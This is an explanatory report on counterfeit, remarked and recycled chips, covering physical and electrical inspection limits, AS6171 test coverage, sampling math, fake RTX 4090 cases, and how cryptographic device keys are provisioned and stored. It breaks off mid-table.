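# Cryptographic device identity as a defense against counterfeit, remarked and recycled chips

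## Kinds of counterfeit chip and the idea of a chip that identifies itself

A counterfeit chip is an integrated circuit sold under a false description of its maker, model, quality, age or history. Some counterfeits are imitations, while others are real products of the named maker that a dealer has pulled out of scrap, relabeled, or bought from a factory with no right to sell them. Buyers traditionally look for counterfeits with microscopes, X-rays and electrical tests. Cryptographic device identity lets them test for a secret key instead. Many chips, including some accelerators (processors built for heavy parallel computation such as AI training), now leave the factory with a device key, which is a secret number unique to each chip. They also come with a device certificate, in which the maker vouches that the key belongs to a genuine chip of a given kind. A buyer's computer can then send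 the chip a problem that only a holder of the key can solve.

How much a cryptographic identity helps depends on the type of fraud. Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor (2013), in *Anti-Counterfeit Techniques*, count a part as counterfeit if it is an unauthorized copy, departs from the original maker's design or performance standards, was made by an unauthorized contractor, is a used or faulty part sold as new or working, or has false markings or documents. This definition is broad enough to include a flawless chip with the wrong date printed on it. They sort counterfeits into seven types: recycled, remarked, overproduced, out-of-specification or defective, cloned, tampered, and sold with forged documents. These types are easier to understand if one follows a chip through its life and looks at who has the chance to cheat at each stage.

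### From wafer to scrap

A chip begins as a layout, a file that describes every layer of the circuit. Most companies that design large chips buy ready-made blocks from other firms, often in several countries, and anyone who handles the files can steal or alter them. A thief can use a stolen layout to make a clone, an unauthorized imitation of a maker's chip or device. Cloners can also work backwards from a finished chip by stripping off its package and imaging the circuit underneath. Someone who alters a layout can produce a tampered chip, such as one with a backdoor that leaks data or a hidden trigger that shuts the circuit down at a critical moment.

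Some counterfeit chips contain no circuit at all. Thubron (2026), in *Fake DDR5 sticks with dummy plastic chips are the latest RAM scam*, described a memory module from the Japanese secondhand market whose "chips" were only plastic or fiberglass. The memory brands G.Skill and V-Color complained of much better imitations, with circuit boards identical to their own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Counterfeit G.Skill and V-Color DDR5 modules hit Chinese marketplaces, impacting company sales* (2026).

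The design house sends its layout to a foundry, which prints many copies of the circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Each copy is a die. Some dies always fail, and the design house largely has to rely on the foundry's count of the failures. A foundry that understates the number of good dies can sell the extras, which are known as overproduced chips. *Counterfeit Electronic Components*, an overview from 2009, describes a contract factory that runs two shifts for its customer and then an unauthorized third, often with cheaper materials and less trained staff. Parts from the third shift carry the same markings as the rest.

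An assembly plant then cuts the wafer into dies, seals each die in a package, runs the final tests and prints the label. Like the foundry, it can hide good chips from the design house. The plant should destroy any chip that fails, or sell it openly as a lower grade, but a dishonest plant can sell it as good, and thieves can steal it from an honest one. Overproduced chips and these rejects are what the trade might call surplus, meaning chips from the genuine production line that the maker never meant to sell. Overproduced chips often skip the maker's full tests, so nobody can be sure that a given one is sound.

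Most buyers identify a chip by its label, which is easy to change. A remarker sands or dissolves the old print, spreads a fresh black coating over the scratches and prints new text on top. The aim is usually a higher price, since military and industrial grades sell for more than commercial ones, but remarkers also do it to make a mixed batch look uniform. The chip underneath often works, at least for a while. Tom's Hardware, covering a relabeling ring that police broke up in Shenzhen, noted that such counterfeits tend to pass inspection and then cause intermittent faults weeks later.

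Chips go from the assembly plant to companies that build boards and systems, either directly or through distributors. Authorized distributors have an agreement with the maker, while independent ones may buy from anybody. Guin and colleagues place most of the risk with the independent ones, because all seven kinds of counterfeit can enter at this point. Forged documents can enter here too. A shipment of chips normally comes with test records and a certificate of conformance (a paper document, unrelated to the device certificate above). A fraudster can invent these, or copy real ones and attach them to a different lot. For an old part, the maker may no longer have the records needed to check them.

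Once a chip is on a board, few people inspect it again. Villasenor and Tehranipoor's *The Hidden Dangers of Chop-Shop Electronics* (IEEE Spectrum, 2013) describes a supply chain that relies on warranties, in which each company vouches for a part to the next, sometimes through half a dozen intermediaries. The tests along the way are mostly meant to catch accidental defects, and a deliberately disguised part only has to pass those tests.

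Chips can re-enter the supply chain after the electronics containing them are scrapped. Recyclers heat old boards, sometimes to 400 °C, until the solder melts, then knock the chips loose and sort them by size and part number. Chips with clean labels and straight pins can go back on sale immediately as new. The others get straightened pins and a new label first. Scrap is plentiful. Guin and colleagues cite a figure that the United States properly recycled only 25% of its electronic waste in 2009.

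A chip that has been through all this is recycled and probably remarked, and it may come with forged papers. The seven kinds therefore overlap, and are better understood as ways of misrepresenting a chip than as separate types of chip.

### What the counts include

Nobody knows how many counterfeit chips are in circulation. The available numbers are counts of reports, and they need careful reading.

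ERAI, a private organization that collects reports of suspect parts and warns the industry about them, publishes an annual total. It counted 786 parts in 2023. In *2024 Annual Report*, Akhoundov reports 1,055 parts for 2024 and describes this as a 25% increase, although the increase from 786 would be 34%. The total then fell by 29.1% to 748 in 2025, a year when world chip sales grew by 25.57%, according to Akhoundov in *2025 Annual Report*.

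Most of that rise and fall comes from one filing in May 2024, when the US government reported a batch of 248 counterfeit fan assemblies, which are not chips. Without them, the counts for the three years are close to flat at 786, 807 and 748, with a drop of about 7% in the last year.

Reports stayed flat while sales jumped, which is still odd because the two had historically moved together. Akhoundov suggests that about 35% of the growth came from high-end AI components, which are harder to counterfeit because of their complexity and the regulations around them. That may be right, but the flat count is weak evidence that accelerators are safe from counterfeiting. Sales are measured in dollars and ERAI's total in parts, so a boom in a small number of very expensive accelerators would raise sales and barely change ERAI's total, whether or not anyone was faking them.

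The total also includes parts listed only as "nonconforming", which means they failed a test but nobody had found signs of fraud. These made up 31% of the 2025 entries, leaving roughly 515 suspected counterfeits. An entry doesn't seem to be a single chip, since 18.9% of the 2025 parts had already appeared in earlier reports. One case can cover many chips. In 2011, the US Senate's armed services committee collected data on 1,800 cases involving about a million suspect parts.

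Independent distributors supplied 48.26% of the 2025 reports to ERAI, test laboratories 32.17%, and the original chip makers 4.02%. Reporting is voluntary and confidential, so the total mainly reflects what people in the open market chose to test and then chose to report. It omits any counterfeits among used accelerators that a company installs without testing, and any that pass every test. Better reporting can't close this gap, because nobody can report a counterfeit they haven't detected. Electrical tests alone miss many counterfeits. Of the suspected counterfeits reported in 2025, 24% had passed electrical tests, 12% had failed them, and the rest had no electrical result on file.

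Government figures have the same weakness. US defense agencies and contractors filed 526 reports of suspected counterfeits in fiscal years 2011 to 2015, according to GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016), an audit for Congress. Officials told the auditors that congressional attention in 2011 and 2012 had increased reporting, and that better purchasing explained part of the later decline. The Department of Defense wasn't checking that its agencies reported as required, so the Defense Logistics Agency may have underreported. Agencies also required different amounts of evidence for a report, which could delay reporting. The Defense Logistics Agency required far more than the Navy did. In August 2022, the department issued an instruction covering both problems.

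Some older estimates are repeated with more confidence than they deserve, including the claim that over 80% of counterfeits are recycled. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (Talukder, Ferdaus and Rahman, 2021) puts recycled chips at more than 80% of the counterfeit market, citing a 2018 tutorial. *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (Guin, Huang and colleagues, 2014) puts recycled and remarked parts together at more than 80% of counterfeit incidents, citing a 2010 trade article by Kessler and Sharpe. IEEE Spectrum puts recycled parts alone at 80 to 90% of counterfeits in circulation, and credits a 2010 estimate by SMT Corp., a Connecticut company that examines suspect components. A Tom Sharpe was vice president of SMT, so all of these figures appear to come from one firm's 2010 estimate, and the later versions don't agree on what the 80% is a share of. It is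 reasonable to believe that used chips made up most of the counterfeits investigators found around 2010, but the figure doesn't support a stronger claim and has no bearing on accelerators in 2026.

The $169 billion figure is even less reliable. Talukder and colleagues give it as the value of the world's counterfeit chips, citing the 2014 survey among other sources. The survey's source is a 2012 press item from the research firm IHS, with a headline about the five most counterfeited types of part representing a "$169 billion potential challenge". This looks like the value of the whole market for those types, including genuine chips. If it were sales of counterfeits, it would equal more than a quarter of all chip sales in 2024. The survey also cites an estimate that counterfeits are around 1% of chip sales, which is at least believable.

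### Serial numbers and private keys

Chipmakers have long tried to keep track of chips by numbering them. The serial number may be printed on the package or stored in permanent memory inside the chip, where engineers call it an electronic chip ID. In either case, anyone who reads the number can copy it. Talukder, Menon and colleagues (2019), in *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory*, warn that electronic chip IDs are open to tampering. They also note that each memory module stores data about its own speed and timing, which counterfeiters can rewrite so that a cheaper module passes its first checks as a better one.

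A list of issued numbers helps a little. If the maker never issued the number, the chip is suspect. If two chips turn up with the same number, at least one is a copy, but the buyer can't tell which from the number alone.

A buyer needs the chip to prove that it holds a secret without revealing the secret. Public-key cryptography does this with two matching keys, a private key that stays inside the chip and a public key that anyone can have.

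Here is a version with tiny numbers. Suppose an accelerator has the private key 7, and its public key is the pair (33, 3). The buyer's server picks a fresh random number, the challenge, and sends it to the chip. Say it is 5. The chip raises 5 to the power of its private key, divides by 33 and sends back the remainder:

5⁷ = 78,125, which leaves 14 when divided by 33.

That 14 is the signature. To check it, the server needs only the public key. It raises 14 to the power 3 and divides by 33:

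14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5 when divided by 33.

The result matches the challenge, so whatever answered holds the private key. The key, 7, never left the chip. The challenge has to be fresh each time because an eavesdropper now knows that 14 is the right answer to 5. That answer would fail if the next challenge were 8, for which the right answer is 2.

With numbers this small, anyone could factor 33 into 3 × 11 and use those factors to work out the private key, 7. Real keys of this type, called RSA keys, use numbers hundreds of digits long, and many chips instead use keys based on elliptic curves, a different branch of mathematics. Nobody has published a practical way to work out the private key from the public one when the keys are of proper size.

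But anyone can make a pair of keys, so a correct signature from an unknown key proves very little. The maker therefore writes a short statement, such as "the public key (33, 3) belongs to a genuine accelerator of model A, serial number 1047", and signs it with its own private key. The statement and signature together are the device certificate. The buyer gets the maker's public key from the maker once and uses it to check the certificate with the same sort of arithmetic as before. In practice, makers put one or two intermediate keys between a closely guarded root key and the devices. Each key signs a certificate for the next, the last one signs the device certificates, and the buyer checks this certificate chain from the device up to the root.

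A certificate isn't secret, so a counterfeiter can copy it into a clone as easily as a serial number, and the copy will look perfect. But the clone will fail the first challenge because it doesn't hold the private key, 7.

All of this assumes that the private key stays inside the chip. Guin and colleagues noted in 2014 that reverse-engineering tools had become good enough to read secret numbers out of some chips, so the protection depends partly on how well the chip physically resists such tools. The method also works only for chips with the necessary circuits, which a maker can't add after shipping. Obsolete parts made up 60.02% of ERAI's entries for 2025, and presumably few of them have a device key. Inspection is the only way to check those that don't.

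### Which statement is false

US defense procurement rules, as quoted in a NASA training handout (2015), define a counterfeit as a part that someone has knowingly misrepresented as an authentic, unmodified part from the original maker. Each of the seven kinds of counterfeit involves a different misrepresentation.

| Kind | False statement | Where the silicon comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Recycled | This chip is unused. | The named maker, usually |
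| Remarked | This chip is the model, grade or date on its label. | A real maker, often the named one |
| Overproduced | The maker released this chip for sale. | The maker's own production line |
| Out-of-specification or defective | This chip passed its tests. | The maker's own production line |
| Cloned | The named maker made this chip. | Somebody else, or there is none |
| Tampered | Nobody has altered this chip. | Often the maker, with changes |
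| Forged papers | These records belong to this chip. | Anywhere |

The right-hand column shows a problem for device identity, because a device key belongs to the silicon, and in most of these rows the silicon is real. A used accelerator that left the factory with a key still has it after three years in a data center, and will respond to a challenge exactly as it did when new. A clone, by contrast, never had a key. An overproduced die may or may not have one, depending on who controls the step that puts keys into chips.

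So a chip can answer a challenge correctly even when the seller is lying about it. For each kind of fraud, the buyer has to identify the seller's false claim about the chip and work out whether anything the chip can prove with its key would contradict that claim.

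## What visual, physical and electrical inspection can find

Inspectors have no key to test, so they look for marks that fraud leaves on the chip. Sanding off a label scratches the package, and prying a chip off an old board strains the chip. But an overproduced chip may have no such marks. Inspection therefore works well against some of the seven kinds of counterfeit and poorly against others, however good the equipment is.

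### From the box to the bare die

Laboratories tend to start with cheap tests that leave the part intact, though the order varies. Hewett's *Methods Used in the Detection of Counterfeit Electronic Components* describes a sequence that starts with the outer packaging and works toward a full functional test.

The inspector compares the lot numbers and date codes on the papers with those on the bags and the chips, and checks that the maker was still producing the part on the stated date. Some fakes fail at this point. *CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Symposium in its Twentieth Year* (Das, 2026) shows a counterfeit Motorola microcontroller with no country of origin on it and a part number in the wrong format. Genuine papers attached to the wrong chips will pass if the numbers agree.

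External visual inspection comes next, mostly under a microscope. Straightened pins have tool marks, and traces of an old label sometimes show through the new one. SAE International's *AS6171/2A Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by External Visual Inspection* (2017) also includes weighing and measuring the part (EEE stands for electrical, electronic and electromechanical). Sanding removes material from the package, so a sanded chip can be slightly too thin or too light.

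A fresh coating can hide the scratches, so the inspector tries to remove it. A mild solvent shows whether the ink rubs off, and a stronger one dissolves a remarker's black coating. Hewett also lists a scrape test. An electron microscope can distinguish sanded plastic from the texture left by a mold. These tests don't detect a used chip that still has its original label, or a clone in a new package. Solvents also can't remove an engraved label, which matters for the graphics cards described below. Curtiss-Wright's *Verification of Authenticity Testing Requirements* (2023), a defense contractor's rules for such tests, also includes a solderability test, because solder sticks badly to old, oxidized pins.

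An X-ray image shows the metal inside the package, including the frame that holds the die and the fine wires that connect the die to the pins. It doesn't show the circuit, because silicon is nearly transparent to X-rays. The laboratory compares the image with one of a known genuine part. If it has no such part, it compares the chips with each other, since chips from one lot should look alike. Das compares X-rays of a genuine AD826, an amplifier chip, and a fake that Das thinks was an assembly reject.

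X-rays also tend to miss places where two layers of a package have separated, which acoustic microscopy is better at finding. A probe sends ultrasound into the part, usually through water, and records the echo from each boundary between materials. Even a very thin layer of air reflects almost all of the sound, so a gap stands out. SAE International's *AS6171/6 Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Acoustic Microscopy* (2016) treats cracks, voids and separated layers as possible signs that someone has used, altered or mishandled a part. These defects don't prove fraud, because bad storage can also split a package.

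In *Counterfeit Electronic Components*, a set of case studies with the same title as the 2009 overview, the component supplier Suntsu describes a lot of 427 FPGAs (chips whose circuits the user can configure) that it received. The chips passed visual inspection, 45 samples looked uniform under X-ray, and the leads had the expected tin-lead finish. The lot then failed acoustic microscopy. This shows that a lot can pass three inspection methods and fail a fourth, but not how often that happens, because Suntsu chose the case to promote its own testing.

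The check on the leads used X-ray fluorescence, in which X-rays make each element in a surface emit X-rays at characteristic energies. If the maker sold a part only with a pure tin finish, finding lead (Pb) in the finish suggests that someone has re-coated the leads. Raman and infrared spectroscopy identify the compounds in plastics and coatings by how they scatter or absorb light. Thermogravimetric analysis tracks the weight of a piece of the package while heating it, and the heating uses up the sample. All of these methods compare materials, so a chip with its original package and finish will pass.

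To see the die, the laboratory has to open the package, either by removing a lid or dissolving the plastic with acid. Dies often carry the maker's logo, a design number and a copyright year, which a remarker can't reach without opening the package. Checking these markings is probably the best test for a false model name. It works less well for a false grade, because makers often sell the same die at several grades. If the laboratory suspects a clone or a tampered chip, it can also strip the circuit layer by layer, photograph each layer and reconstruct the design.

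The simplest electrical test applies a voltage to each pin and records the current. Others measure steady voltages and switching speed, and the most demanding run the chip at its full rated speed. Burn-in runs the chip hot for a long period to expose early failures. The cheaper tests are much weaker. *Counterfeit Electronic Components Identification* (Goetz and Varma, 2017) describes two boards at Northrop Grumman that failed because a memory chip from a broker couldn't write to certain addresses at system speed. A test of steady voltages would probably have passed that chip. A chip's electrical behavior also drifts with use, which more specialized measurements can sometimes detect.

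| Method | Effect on the part | Counterfeits that may leave no trace |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and packaging | None | Any kind with consistent papers |
| External visual inspection | None | Overproduced chips, rejects, careful clones, tampered chips |
| Solvent and surface tests | Spoils the finish | Everything except chips with an altered surface |
| X-ray | Usually none | Overproduced chips, false grades, used chips, rejects with a faulty circuit |
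| Acoustic microscopy | Usually none | Overproduced chips, well-packaged clones, gently removed used chips |
| Material analysis | None, or uses up a sample | Any chip with its original package and finish |
| Opening and layer imaging | Destroys it | Overproduced chips, used chips, false grades |
| Electrical tests | Usually none, but burn-in adds wear | Overproduced chips, good clones, lightly used chips |

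An overproduced chip with no defects could pass all of these tests, because it differs from a legitimate chip only in being sold without authorization.

### AS6171 and its coverage measures

Few buyers would pay for every test on every part, so SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes AS6171 to help buyers and laboratories agree on how much testing is enough. The standard is meant for parts that the buyer can't trace back to the original maker. SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016) warns that "No amount of testing can confirm an item as authentic", because that would require an unbroken record of custody from the maker. A pass means only that the laboratory found no sign of fraud.

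The amount of testing depends on a risk score. In the overview *SAE AS6171*, Azarian (2022), chair of the responsible committee, explains that the score combines how likely the supplier is to deliver a counterfeit, how a part failure would affect the product, and the worst that a product failure could cause. Shortages of the part and earlier problem reports adjust the score, which places the part in one of five tiers: very low, low, moderate, high or critical.

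Moderate is the default tier if nobody has assessed the risk. Azarian's sample plan for a complex chip in this tier has ten tests. Five are external visual inspections, two use X-ray fluorescence, and the other three take a flat X-ray image, open the package, and run a DC test (steady voltages and currents) at room temperature. The laboratory does the general visual inspection on the whole lot and the other tests on samples. This plan might have missed both problems described above because it lacks the tests that exposed them. It has no acoustic microscopy, which Suntsu needed, and no test at full speed, where the Northrop Grumman boards failed.

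A companion document, AS6171/1, gives a way to measure how good a plan is. It lists 69 defects that may point to counterfeiting, such as damaged pins, missing bond wires and wrong materials. The measure, counterfeit defect coverage, is the average level of confidence that the plan would detect each defect relevant to a type of part.

Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that only five defects were relevant and the plan would detect them with 95%, 95%, 90%, 45% and 0% confidence. The coverage is

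(95 + 95 + 90 + 45 + 0) ÷ 5 = 65%.

That matches the target for the moderate tier. The defect at 45% is below the target, so it counts as under-covered, and the one at 0% counts as not covered. According to SAE International, the laboratory has to give its customer a list of the defects in each category. These lists are arguably more useful than the average. If a counterfeit has only the fifth defect, this plan will miss it every time, even though the plan's coverage is 65%.

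The 65% figure is an average over defects, not the chance of catching a fake. A laboratory only has to notice one defect to catch a fake, so it is more likely to catch a crude fake, which may have a dozen defects, than a good clone, which may have one or two.

AS6171/1 also defines counterfeit type coverage, which relates the detected defects to kinds of counterfeit. Azarian reported in 2022 that the committee was removing this measure. It seems to have little meaning for overproduced chips, which may have no defects to detect. The document also includes a procedure for finding the test sequence with the most coverage for a given cost and time. Laboratories may use this procedure in every tier except critical. None of these measures applies to tampered chips.

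SAE has been revising the whole set of documents. According to Das, most of the revised parts were finished as of April 2026 but waiting for a joint release, while AS6171/1, which has new defect definitions and coverage figures, still had to go to a vote. The additions include several kinds of microscopy and surface analysis, a method for checking a chip's reconstructed wiring for hidden functions, and methods for whole assemblies, which matter here because buyers usually receive an accelerator already mounted on a board. University of Maryland's *2026 Counterfeit Parts and Materials Symposium at College Park* (2026) describes a June conference where speakers presented the updates and an SAE online tool for choosing tests.

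### How often laboratories are right

Coverage figures are predictions, and for years there was little public evidence of their accuracy. In 2022, Azarian still listed unbiased data on test effectiveness among the field's needs.

Richman (2022) describes a blind study that the University of Maryland's Center for Advanced Life Cycle Engineering ran with SMT Corp. until December 2020. The study used eleven types of part, and laboratories received both genuine and counterfeit examples. They tested five of the types under AS6171 and recorded which of the 69 defects they saw with each method. External visual inspection did particularly well on all five, but the defects reported varied substantially between laboratories.

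In *Analysis of Standards-Based Counterfeit Microelectronics Detection Methods*, Richman, Azarian and colleagues (2025) present what they describe as the first quantitative data on counterfeit testing. They conclude that the standard's methods work against remarked and cloned parts. However, two of the cloned part types had few defects, and a counterfeiter could have corrected all of them.

Both conclusions seem reasonable, but five types of part are too few to give a detection rate for the market. The AS6171 tests covered only remarked, recycled and cloned parts, not overproduced chips. SMT Corp. sells this kind of testing, although the blind design makes that less of a worry.

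Foster (2022), of the US Defense Logistics Agency, summarizes several exercises in which laboratories tested the same components. Error rates, counting both missed counterfeits and false alarms, typically exceeded 10% and reached 64%. Laboratories with more staff turnover were less accurate. Results improved from year to year as the laboratories got feedback, which suggests that much of the error comes from people misreading what they see, and less from the instruments.

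False alarms are a bigger problem when fakes are rare. Suppose a laboratory catches 80% of fakes and wrongly rejects 10% of genuine parts. In a lot of 1,000 parts with 20 fakes, it would flag 16 fakes and 98 genuine parts, so about six out of seven alarms would be wrong. Foster notes that a false alarm can delay the search for a replacement part by months or years.

A more automated test might reduce this dependence on judgment. Richman (2026), in *Degradation Assessment of Microelectronic Devices Using Side-Channel Power Modulation Analysis*, applies a varying signal to a chip and uses software to compare the resulting spectrum with that of other chips. The method made screening for counterfeits faster and more consistent, but the experiment used logic gates, flip-flops and amplifiers. It may not work as well on an accelerator, which contains billions of transistors.

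### The arithmetic of sampling

Even a perfect test can only find fakes that are in the sample. If a fraction *p* of a large lot is fake, a part chosen at random is genuine with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such parts are all genuine with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one fake is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 2% of the parts in a lot are fake and a laboratory tests 20 of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one fake is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, so about two times out of three the laboratory would report a clean sample from a lot that contains fakes.

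If 2% of parts are fake and the test catches only 80% of the fakes it examines, each part tested has a 0.8 × 0.02 = 1.6% chance of setting off a correct alarm. Testing 20 parts then has a 1 − 0.984²⁰, or about 28%, chance of catching at least one fake, compared with about 33% for a perfect test. Testing 40 parts with the weaker test would raise the chance to about 48%, so doubling the sample helps more here than perfecting the test. To reach 95%, a laboratory would need to test 149 parts with the perfect test or 186 with the weaker one.

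This is a large number of parts to destroy. Visual inspection is useful despite its limits partly because a laboratory can do it on every part in the lot.

The formula assumes that the laboratory picks parts at random. *Standards-Based Detection of Counterfeit Electronic Parts*, by Azarian, notes that AS6171 requires this. The formula also assumes that the lot is much larger than the sample, so it slightly understates the chance of finding a fake in a small delivery. If 2 accelerators in a delivery of 100 are fake and the buyer tests 20 with a perfect test, the chance of finding at least one fake is about 36%.

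Sampling works very well when a dealer fills the whole lot with fakes, because almost any part tested can expose the fraud, but it is likely to miss a few fakes mixed into a genuine lot. Recycled chips may be mixed in this way by accident, since a broker's stock can come from many sources.

### Fake RTX 4090 cards

The most detailed recent cases of counterfeit processors involve the RTX 4090, an Nvidia gaming graphics card that can also run AI models. In 2025 a technician in China received four for repair and found that three had dies from the older RTX 3080 or 3090, according to TechSpot's *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies* (2026).

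A fake RTX 4090 graphics card that reached the American repair shop Northwest Repair in 2026 was harder to spot. Thubron, in *Repair shop discovers near-perfect fake RTX 4090 with laser-etched VRAM*, reports that the computer couldn't detect the card and that the card's memory supply had a short circuit. The shop's technician, known as Tony, has years of experience moving processors between boards, but at first he saw nothing suspicious. The board had no heat discoloration, and every large chip was in place. Under the microscope, he noticed a solder pad that someone seemed to have cleaned. Someone had also ground down the memory chips and the processor and engraved new markings on them.

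According to heise online's *Almost perfect forgery*, the board came from a real Asus RTX 4090, and the processor was marked "AD102-300-A1", the correct designation for that card. The capacitors around the die revealed the forgery because they were laid out as in the previous generation. Tony thought that only a graphics card factory could produce work of this quality, which may be true, but the workmanship is the only evidence for it.

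An inspector who relied on the label would have passed this card, and a solvent wouldn't have helped because the marking was engraved. An inspector who knew to compare the capacitors could have caught the fake with a photograph of a genuine card. The fake also didn't have to pass an electrical test. An RTX 3000-series die has different connections, so it could never have worked on that board. The owner already knew the card was dead, but people normally assume a dead card needs repair and don't suspect fraud.

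The real but empty boards probably come from the AI boom. As heise online explains, export restrictions on fast processors have created a gray market in which people take the processor and memory off gaming cards and put them on new boards for AI data centers. Some of the stripped cards then go back on sale.

Other fakes are much cruder. In June 2026 TechSpot reported that a Chinese hardware dealer, Brother Zhang, had paid 1,500 yuan (about $221) for a secondhand RTX 4090, about a tenth of the going price heise online gives for a good one. The processor had the right designation but in the wrong typeface, it lacked the usual QR code, and the code "TW 3043E2" implied that it was made in 2030. When Zhang took the card apart, he found that the die was a piece of plastic glued to the board and that the memory was also fake.

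### Why large accelerators are hard to inspect

The memory chips on an RTX 4090 sit on the board around the processor, where an inspector can see them. The largest data-center accelerators have their memory inside the processor's package, in stacks of thin dies next to the processor die on a shared base. An inspector can't see the markings on the individual memory dies, which are often beneath a lid or a heat sink.

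This arrangement makes most of the methods above less effective. In a flat X-ray image, the thousands of tiny connections in each stack overlap with those of the layers above and below. A three-dimensional scan can separate them, but it takes longer and exposes the chip to more radiation, which is one of the causes of degradation that Richman studies. In acoustic microscopy, every boundary in the stack reflects some of the sound, so less of it reaches the lower layers. A buyer may also be reluctant to put an expensive module under water for this test.

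Opening the package destroys the accelerator, and the laboratory needs a genuine one for comparison, which it may also have to destroy. This hardly matters for a part that costs a few dollars, but for an accelerator it can cost more than the expected loss from fraud. Opening even one accelerator from a delivery of eight is a large expense, and if only one of the eight is fake, the laboratory has a seven in eight chance of missing it.

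Full electrical testing is usually impractical too. It requires a custom socket, strong cooling and a test program that the chipmaker has little reason to share. Even for simpler chips, the University of Florida course slides *Counterfeit Detection and Avoidance* (2018) put test time at several hours per part. For microprocessors, the slides list only key DC measurements at room temperature and at the limits of the rated temperature range, which cover very little of what such a chip does.

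A buyer can detect some frauds by mounting the accelerator in a server and running demanding software on it. An older die with a new label will be too slow or won't start, and missing memory will show up as soon as a program tries to fill it. Building a clone that could keep up with a real accelerator is also very difficult. The more likely frauds therefore involve real, working silicon, such as used accelerators sold as new. If a seller has cleaned such an accelerator and left the original labels and heat sink in place, an inspector may find little evidence of use except wear on the connectors.

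## How a chip receives its identity and proves it

Opening a large accelerator to inspect it can cost more than the fraud would, whereas requesting a signature from it costs almost nothing. But the signature is only as trustworthy as the process that gave the chip its key, which engineers call provisioning. If a factory puts the same key in two chips, or the maker signs a certificate for a key that was never in a chip, the buyer's signature check will still pass. Most provisioning happens on the test floor, where a machine already has an electrical connection to every chip.

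### Provisioning, step by step

Chowdhury, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), who work at Intel, describe how provisioning goes when an outside company tests and packages the chips:

1. A test machine makes each die generate a key pair, or loads one into it.
2. The machine reads out the public key and puts it in a file with the die's own identifier. A signature on the file protects it from changes on the way.
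3. The file goes to a certificate facility, which sends a request for each chip to a certificate authority, a system that holds a signing key and issues certificates with it.
4. The authority signs a device certificate for each public key. The facility returns the certificates to the test house and may also publish them.
5. During final testing, the test house writes each certificate into its chip and then physically disables access to that storage.

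If the die generates its own keys, the private key never leaves it, so a thief cannot steal that key from the certificate facility. Loading keys from outside is cheaper, according to Chowdhury and colleagues. However, at least one copy of the private key has then existed outside the chip, and the buyer must trust that someone deleted it.

The certificate isn't secret, so the maker can keep it in a database instead of in the chip and look it up by serial number. One reason to do this is the size of the certificate's signature. A conventional elliptic-curve signature takes up 96 bytes, but one type designed to resist quantum computers takes up 4,627, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*. Chips have too little one-time programmable memory to hold many signatures of that size.

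Caliptra is an open design for a security block, about a quarter of a square millimeter in area, that chipmakers build into larger chips. Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. Because the design is public, anyone can see details that most makers keep private, including where provisioning can go wrong.

The weakest point is probably the request for a signature. The certificate authority receives a public key in a message and has to decide whether the key came from a chip. The Caliptra specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2025) warns that with version 1.0, an attacker between the chip and the signing machine could substitute their own key and get a genuine certificate for a key stored on a laptop rather than in a chip. In the newer design, the chip adds a checksum to the request that only a holder of a shared secret can compute, and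 the signing machine verifies it before signing.

Caliptra also restricts when the factory can do each step. A chip moves through a series of states (raw, test, manufacturing, production). Fuses record the state, so the chip can only move forward. The factory writes the device secret in the manufacturing state. Moving to production then closes the test connections that an attacker could use to look inside. A scrap state erases the chip's secrets and could in principle stop a failed chip from passing as a good one.

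Who signs a chip's certificate depends on who the chip is made for. Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, in *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, distinguish three arrangements. A company that makes chips for itself runs the whole process. A vendor that sells on the open market signs the certificates and ships the chips ready to use. A vendor that builds for one particular customer may ship chips with a secret but no signed certificate, and the customer signs one for each chip on arrival. If one of these unsigned chips leaked onto the open market, it would have a working key, but an outside buyer would have nothing to check it against.

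The factory may be dishonest. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning*, written for another open security design, assumes that neither the foundry nor the test house can be trusted to keep certain secrets. This assumption is sensible for anyone worried about overproduced chips.

### Fuses, PUFs and separate security chips

Many chips keep their secret in fuses, tiny elements that a programming voltage changes permanently. Each fuse stores one bit, and Caliptra's device secret is 512 bits long. Fuses are simple and reliable, but they hold the secret even when the chip has no power, so someone with the right microscope can try to read it. Caliptra therefore stores the secret in scrambled form, and only the circuit holds the key to unscramble it, so an attacker would need both the scrambled secret and the key.

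A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit that derives a secret number from random variations in a chip's silicon, so the chip doesn't have to store the secret. A common kind uses ordinary memory cells. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1 before anything has written to it, and tiny differences between its transistors largely determine which. The pattern differs from chip to chip but is mostly the same each time a given chip powers on.

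The key must be the same at every start, because one wrong bit makes every signature fail. The chip corrects errors in the cells' startup values with a stored note that doesn't need to be secret. Suppose one bit of the key is 1, and the three cells assigned to it start up as 1, 0, 1. The chip writes the key bit three times, as 1, 1, 1, and notes that only the middle cell differs. At a later start, the middle cell changes and the cells read 1, 1, 1. The chip flips the middle value, as the note indicates, to get 1, 0, 1, and a majority vote recovers the key bit, 1. The note doesn't reveal the key, because cells reading 0, 1, 0 with a key bit of 0 would have produced the same note. Real designs use more cells and more efficient codes.

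Chowdhury and colleagues call PUFs one of the most effective options and describe the resulting keys as "unextractable", which seems too strong. There is nothing to read while the chip is off, but the chip has to rebuild the secret for each use, and a well-equipped attacker could try to measure it then. Heat and age also make the cells less consistent, so the error correction needs a safety margin.

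The third option is to put the key in a separate security chip on the same board, the best-known kind being the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) found in many computers. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that created the TPM, notes in its *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) that a dedicated chip can have better defenses against physical probing than a large processor. However, an attacker can tap the wires between the two chips or intercept the signals they carry.

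For counterfeits, I would put more weight on a different drawback, which is easiest to see in a comparison.

| Place | When the power is off | Main weakness | What the key identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuses | The secret is in the silicon | An attacker may read the fuses | The die |
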